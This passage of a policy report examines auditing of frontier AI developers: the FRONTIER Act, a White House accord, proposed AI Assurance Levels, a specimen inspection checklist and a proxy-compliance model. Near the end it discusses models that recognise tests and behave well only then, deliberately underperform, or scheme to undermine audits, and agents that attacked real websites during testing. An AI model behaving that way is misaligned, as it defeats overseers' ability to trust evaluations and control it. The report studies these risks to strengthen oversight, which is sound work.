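The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and there was no public sign of a vote by early December. Democrats take control of the House when a new Congress sits in January 2027, as Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) notes in a report on another bill. Unfinished bills lapse then, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. The bill has supporters in both parties, and OpenAI backs its independent audits without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent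 audits of AI models*. Some in the industry have objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

The bill could also end the Illinois audits if a later Congress passes it unchanged. One section bars states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk rules on frontier developers for audits, transparency or incident reports. Trahan's office lists SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the section's targets. Developers would have a single set of rules, which for the largest would be more demanding than those in Illinois. But for companies with between $500 million and $5 billion in revenue, a yearly federal compliance audit would replace the Illinois one, and some might escape audits because they spend too little on AI development.

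### How a developer could satisfy one clause on paper

Under the FRONTIER Act, the report of a compliance audit must assess a developer's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. Suppose a developer appoints a chief safety officer, and its framework requires this officer to approve every new model before release. The company could show the auditor four documents:

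1. a board resolution appointing the officer
2. a job description that gives the officer power to delay a release
3. an organisation chart on which the officer reports directly to the chief executive
4. a signed approval for each of the year's five releases.

The auditor reads them at the company's offices and takes no copies, since the bill lets the company require both. All four are genuine, so the auditor can honestly report that the company designated and empowered a senior person and substantially complied with its framework.

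But the chief executive may have announced each launch date before the safety tests were finished, and the officer may have signed each form an hour before release. An officer who could never have refused would leave the same records as one with real authority, so an auditor could not tell which kind of officer had signed by examining all five approvals, or even fifty.

An auditor could investigate further by comparing the time of each signature with the time the test results arrived, asking for an example of a release that the officer had delayed, and speaking privately to the staff who ran the tests. The bill guarantees enough access to records, systems and people to do this, but it does not require the auditor to use that access. It requires only "generally accepted" auditing methods, and this young field has few of them.

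A vaguer framework would make the clause even easier to satisfy. If it only required the officer to "consider" the test results, a line in the minutes saying the officer had done so would be enough. The American standard for testing DNA software was also vague enough to be satisfied easily.

The bill offers some protection because the report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so an attentive official could notice if the auditor spoke to nobody. The Department of Commerce could do more by using its minimum requirements for frameworks to specify what evidence a developer must keep of decisions to release a model.

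### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 fits on one page. It describes four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that models do not break into systems.
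2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external auditors and ensures that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could be valuable because directors can overrule managers. If an auditor reports only to the managers it criticises, its findings may go no further. The accord also makes the company's own team responsible for routine checks and uses outsiders to test them, much as the Defense Science Board's task force recommended for nuclear units.

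The accord leaves almost everything else open. The National Law Review lists omissions including auditor qualifications, rules on auditor independence, testing methods and any duty to publish the results. The accord also sets no interval between audits. The words "as intended" make the company's intentions the standard. A monitoring system designed to examine one conversation in a thousand would pass if it did so, even if this was far too few to catch a dangerous model.

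Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord acknowledges that the government might later turn the four layers into law. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

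The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, gives the accord qualified support. It likes that developers may choose an auditor without a government licence, because it thinks licensing tends to hamper innovation. Audits could reveal faulty processes before anyone is hurt, and could later help a court decide whether a company had been reckless or had suffered a true accident. Cato also suggests that, because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish those that break them.

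The FTC could plausibly act against a company that falsely claimed to have an external auditor, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", since the accord does not define the word. Cato asks who would decide whether they were. It also worries that new developers have promised nothing, that smaller ones had no part in writing the rules, and that the government's powers have no clear limits. An administration could use such vagueness to punish a company it disliked. A published standard would reduce that danger, which gives supporters of light regulation their own reason to want one, and would also make audits more informative.

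### Whether licensed auditors would compete to be lenient

The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 draw on the idea of governments licensing private organisations to check AI developers. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version in 2023. Fathom promotes another and was the source of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Under these proposals, the government decides what level of safety to require, and licensed organisations compete to find good ways of measuring it.

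The case for this division of work is mainly practical. The technology changes faster than legislators can rewrite technical rules, and private organisations may find it easier than a government agency to recruit people who understand it. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing expert organisations instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom also welcomed the Act as the basis for a competitive marketplace of verifiers. The NIST reactor case gives this argument some support, because the NRC's fixed procedures did not lead its inspectors to the hazard.

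In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the economist Scholl argues that competition among IVOs would reward the wrong qualities, as it did among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundles. If an agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The government certified the agencies, as it would IVOs. But a strict agency lost customers at once, while a lenient one might not suffer for years, and the harm never threatened its survival. Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price.

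Scholl also doubts that customers would correct this. Someone buying a building wants it to have passed a strict fire inspection because they could lose the building. But an AI service's customers would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe, and they may prefer a developer that spends more on features.

The comparison with rating agencies is strong in that developers choose their auditors in every American scheme discussed here, but it fits some of the schemes less well in other respects. Scholl mainly criticises Fathom's proposal, in which developers opt in and gain some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would compel very large developers to take part. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

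How much this threat matters depends on whether the government checks IVOs' work or waits for a disaster. Suppose a lenient IVO repeatedly approves a developer whose models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Five years have about a 95% chance of passing without one, and the IVO will look reliable throughout. Now suppose the government orders a second organisation to repeat one assessment in five, chosen at random. If each repeat has an even chance of exposing the leniency, the IVO has about a 65% chance of being caught over ten six-monthly assessments. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the power to reproduce an assessment may matter more than the power to revoke a licence.

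The threat could also make IVOs too cautious. An IVO that lists every conceivable weakness is better protected if something goes wrong, so its reports might fill up with trivial findings, as nuclear inspections did after Minot. The bill limits this pressure by shielding IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, but this also removes one of the penalties that might deter a careless auditor.

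Random assignment would prevent developers from choosing their own IVO. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing. This is only partly right, because IVOs could still compete on accuracy. A government could give more assignments to those whose findings held up when somebody else repeated the work, much as the Gujarat experiment rewarded accurate auditors. The government would first need enough qualified organisations and a way to tell which of two conflicting assessments was right.

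## The proposed AI Assurance Levels and a specimen inspection of an AI developer

An auditor who tests one model for two weeks and one who spends a year inside the company can both call their work an audit, and a reader of the published summary may not be able to tell how much was checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. Each level states how much confidence an audit supports, given what the auditor could see and what they took on trust.

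Miles Brundage used to lead policy work at OpenAI. He published the proposal when he launched his nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) (Fortune, 2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become an auditor. Several of his 47 co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if such audits became common. That is a reason for some caution about their call for more auditing, but the levels are useful even to someone who rejects that call.

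### What an auditor can conclude at each level

The costs in the table are the proposal's own loose estimates.

| Level, length and cost | What the auditor may see | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an external interface, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents, key staff | Most of the company's statements, including those about training | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
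| 2, moderate: several months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and staff followed the release procedure for this model |
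| 3, high: several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, training data, any process or decision, internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| 4, very high: continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, the computing hardware and short-notice visits to sites | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

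At levels 1 and 2, auditors can find mistakes and negligence but would probably miss a determined fraud. At level 3, they should expose most concealment. Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as rival governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

Auditors at higher levels also examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the whole. An auditor might test the public chatbot while staff use a more dangerous model internally. Or the company might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards.

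The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Why the best current practice is at level 1

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The few with more access usually tested one model, once, under a private contract, and paid little attention to how the company's staff worked. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest level 1 audits, though they concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. The review went further than most but still relied on the company's answers about training.

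They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. No outsider who has published a review of Anthropic or OpenAI has claimed to reach it. The assessments OpenAI arranged in November are closer to level 2 in length. But a level 2 auditor should be able to interview staff across safety, security, policy and product, and OpenAI restricts whom some of its assessors may question.

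GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends going further, with continuous assessment, employee-like access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would have much in common with level 3. However, level 3 also requires funding from someone other than the audited company, and Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator itself.

### Why levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible

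At the two highest levels, an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing from the evidence. This is very hard to establish, because an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power, is a partial remedy. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips running for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its records explain 6.9 million of them. The auditor doesn't know what happened in the other 300,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the total, but can rule out any hidden training on those chips that needed more than that. The calculation fails if the company has chips the auditor doesn't know about or if someone has falsified the records. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult to do well, and expect auditors at lower levels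 to take claims about computing on trust.

Secrecy is a second obstacle, since the information that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. Arms inspectors face the same problem. A zero-knowledge proof could help by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but the method is still too slow to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations on secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

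Auditors would also have to notice changes as they happen. Embedded auditors could do some of this, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants in the United States. Automatic monitoring could do more, but the tools need further development.

Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Those dates look optimistic because level 2 does not seem to have been achieved on time.

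### Safeguards against a "checkbox exercise"

Standards that are too rigid lead auditors to tick boxes and miss the real risks, while standards that are too loose let developers shop for favourable opinions. The proposal's main safeguards against these failures are findings that expire, reviews that follow important events, freedom for auditors to change their methods, and a body that audits the auditors.

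Each finding would state the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version, its safety settings and how users reach it. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower level until someone reviewed the change. How often auditors checked something would depend on how fast it changes:

- They would examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year.
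- A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review.
- Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings.

An invented calendar shows why yearly audits are not enough. Suppose an auditor examines a developer's newest model on 1 January 2026 and returns a year later. The developer releases a new model on the first day of March, May, July, September and November. Five releases fall between the two audits, and for ten months of the year the newest model is one the auditor has not examined. If the auditor takes two months to write the report, it is out of date on the day it appears. This schedule is not far-fetched. METR's first two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came out only five months apart but concerned different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The methods may age too, since AI systems are evolving faster than the ways of evaluating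 them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

A full level 1 audit after each of the five releases would cost at least $1.5 million. Reviewing only the changes would be cheaper, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to invalidate a finding. Certificates would lapse within a week if every small adjustment counted, but a rule triggered only by a new model name would let a developer remove a safety filter and keep its certificate.

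Findings about staff conduct should stay valid longer than findings about a model. If a company has carefully reviewed its last ten releases, it will probably review the next one carefully too, even if the model is new.

Auditors would also choose their own tests and measures of success, and could widen an audit if they found something worrying. To stop auditors from picking whichever measure gives the result they want, Brundage and colleagues suggest having them write down their questions and criteria before seeing the results. They also want companies to promise not to keep the test questions or train models on them without the auditor's consent.

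The body that audits the auditors would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards, accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. The precedent is only moderately encouraging because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing since that reform. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, which could reduce their dependence on developers' money.

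### A specimen checklist

The checklist below is an illustration, and no regulator or auditor uses it. The developer and the deficiencies are invented. The checklist is written for an inspector with roughly level 2 access to records, staff and systems.

| Item | What a document would prove | What records would prove | What a live test would prove | Deficiency recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff complete and sign off safety evaluations before each release | The company has a rule requiring sign-off | Whether each approval came after the last test result | Whether the released model gives similar results when the inspector repeats a test | Staff approved one of five releases seven hours before a required test had finished |
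| The company logs all access to model weights | The company has a rule on who may have access | Whether each logged access had approval | Whether the system blocks an unapproved account and logs an approved one | The inspector opened a weights file with an approved account, and no log entry appeared |
| Staff report serious incidents within three days | The company has a deadline and a procedure | How long staff took to report the incidents they recognised | Whether staff recognise and report a staged incident in time | Staff took five days to report one of eight incidents |
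| Test environments have no connection to the internet | The company designed a closed network | Whether the settings for past tests matched the design | Whether a program inside can reach a server the inspector controls | The program reached the server through a software-update service |

With only five releases, the inspector can check every approval. The inspector should take the time of the last test result from the testing system, because whoever fills in the approval form could enter a convenient time. Repeating a test shows whether the company reported its result accurately. Brundage and colleagues also want level 2 auditors to compare statistical "signatures" of the model they examined with those of the model the public uses. Without that comparison, a company could test a cautious version and release a different one.

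A random sample of 30 entries from an access log of 40,000 would almost certainly miss a single theft. But because the log is digital, the inspector can run a program that compares all 40,000 entries with the list of approvals. Even a complete check can't find an access that the system never logged, so the inspector also opens a file and looks for that access in the log.

The incident register has a similar gap, because it contains only what staff recognised as incidents. The inspector should also sample alerts from the company's monitoring system to look for incidents that nobody reported. The staged incident tests how staff respond when they don't know anyone is watching. At least one senior manager would have to know about it, so that the company didn't shut down its services or call the police.

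The live test matters most for the network. In 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites while companies were testing the agents' hacking skills, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A diagram of a closed network would have been little protection. But a successful live test proves only that the inspector's program found no way out that day. An AI agent with better hacking skills might find one, and an engineer might open a connection the next morning. Leaving the program running after the visit would catch the new connection, but not a way out that only a more skilful agent could find.

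The developer would soon learn these four items, and its staff might be careful about approvals only in the month before the visit. An inspector could add items the developer can't predict, as tanker inspectors do.

### What a checklist cannot settle

Suppose the developer passes all four items. Its staff ran the required evaluations, but those evaluations may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain how this depends on access:

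- With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its replies.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- With white-box access, the auditor can examine all the internal calculations and train the model further.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor sees information about how the company built the model, including code, training data and its own test results.

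An auditor with black-box access can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. But the number of possible requests is practically unlimited, so a series of refusals cannot prove that the ability is absent. An auditor with white-box access can also train the model further. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so this test may reveal abilities that the safety training normally keeps out of the model's replies. Finding none is better evidence of their absence than a refusal is, though a more skilful auditor might still find some.

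A checklist could include an item on whether the company had tried such training. An inspector would have to record "yes" for a half-hearted attempt as well as a serious one, and only an expert could tell them apart. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related question of how to make sure evaluators with access produce useful results.

Developers reasonably fear that deeper access could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in secure rooms at the company, or through an interface that lets them analyse the weights without copying them. They admit that researchers still need to work out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure.

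They also warn of audit washing, since a favourable report based only on black-box tests may discourage closer examination. Casper also co-wrote the assurance-level and GovAI proposals, so the agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

Tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. If it behaved the same way under test, 3,000 tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Now suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 tests remain informative, and the chance of exposing the problem falls to 26%. In both cases, the company's records would show 3,000 tests completed and signed off.

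Evaluators take this possibility seriously. It was one of METR's main objections to Anthropic's first sabotage report, and Brundage and colleagues want level 2 auditors to examine models' inner workings for signs of deliberate underperformance. In January 2026, they thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. Those months have passed, so auditors can no longer safely rely on that assumption, though systems may still be unable to do this.

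In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in September 2026 that it was very difficult to make sure that results apply outside the test settings. The remark covers every reason tests may fail to predict behaviour. It confirms that the problem is unsolved but does not show how often models recognise tests.

Finally, a list leaves out hazards that nobody has thought of. The specimen checklist has an item on whether test environments are connected to the internet, but none on whether the agents inside can message one another, as about 1,200 did in the Hugging Face incident. An inspector would be more likely to learn of this by asking engineers what had surprised them lately. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems any way they can. A checklist can reserve time for this kind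 of search even though it can't specify the findings in advance.

### Why a developer might stop at the paperwork

A company that knows all this might still decide to satisfy the list and do little else. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to explore when that pays. They define proxy compliance as meeting a visible requirement while reducing harm by less than would be best for society. The model has three steps:

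1. An AI vendor chooses how auditable its product will be, *t*, and how far to reduce the risk of harm, *e*.
2. A customer buys the product only if *t* reaches a fixed minimum, and then decides how closely to monitor it, *m*.
3. Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the initial risk. The vendor pays a penalty if there is evidence against it.

The probability that such evidence exists is

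p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how much evidence auditability and monitoring produce. Independent audits add a further amount, Δ, to the vendor's exposure to penalties, and the vendor can't reduce it by being less open.

In this model, the vendor never makes its product more auditable than the minimum, because doing so costs money and helps produce evidence against the vendor. A customer that would find it expensive to switch vendors has less reason to monitor, since finding a problem gives it little leverage. Less monitoring means less risk of a penalty, so the vendor does less to prevent harm.

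In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the initial risk of harm is 60% and the best outcome for society is to remove it entirely.

| Setting | Reduction in risk | Remaining risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audits | 23 points | 37% |
| Low switching costs, no independent audits | 33 points | 27% |
| Low switching costs, strong independent audits | 60 points | 0% |

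The vendor is equally auditable in all three settings, so a customer who looked only at auditability could not tell the safest product from the most dangerous.

In the example, with no monitoring, the minimum of 0.2 gives a probability of evidence of 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 0.18. The vendor reduces the risk by the same amount as its exposure to penalties, so independent audits must add about 0.42 to reach the full 0.60. Audits of this strength work however expensive it is to switch vendors.

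Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real companies. They also assume that there is only one vendor, that everybody knows the initial risk, and that the vendor chooses once, with no reputation to protect afterwards. The assumption about the initial risk is the hardest to accept for frontier AI, where even the developer may not know how dangerous a model is. Vendors with a reputation to protect might behave better than the model predicts, since a company that expects to sell more products has more to lose from a scandal.

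The result about audits also depends heavily on how the model defines them. The model treats Δ as a source of evidence that the vendor can't control, so a large enough Δ unsurprisingly solves the problem. The difficult question is whether a real audit would provide such evidence. Burnat and Davidson recognise this, and note that auditors and the companies they audit can share an interest in appearing rigorous. An audit that only appears rigorous would add almost nothing to Δ.

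### The case for a checklist as a minimum

The model also gives a reason to set minimum requirements. If customers do not monitor and there are no independent audits, a minimum of 0.2 leads the vendor to reduce the risk by 18 points. By the same formula, raising the minimum to about 0.92 would lead it to remove all 60 points, provided the product was still worth selling. Burnat and Davidson assume in their equations that being more auditable always produces more usable evidence. A list of requirements might do that if it required access logs and test results, but not if it required statements of principle.

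Basic records also make deeper audits possible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) identifies incomplete documentation and poor system logs as major obstacles to auditing AI, and reports that people in this fast-moving industry often regard documentation as optional and too time-consuming. An expert who arrives after an incident can't reconstruct who copied a model's weights if nobody kept a log. A checklist that only made companies keep such logs would still help that expert.

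A fixed list can also catch ordinary negligence. Checking when staff approved a release takes much less skill than judging whether a model is hiding an ability, so a regulator could do it at every developer. To get a clean result, a dishonest company would have to falsify its records, which would create more evidence for a whistleblower to reveal.

The list may use up the time meant for everything else, as it did for the NRC's inspectors. A regulator could guard against this by limiting the share of an auditor's hours spent on the list. If a level 2 audit took 1,000 hours and the four specimen items took 100, auditors would have 900 left for repeating evaluations, interviewing staff and following up anything odd.
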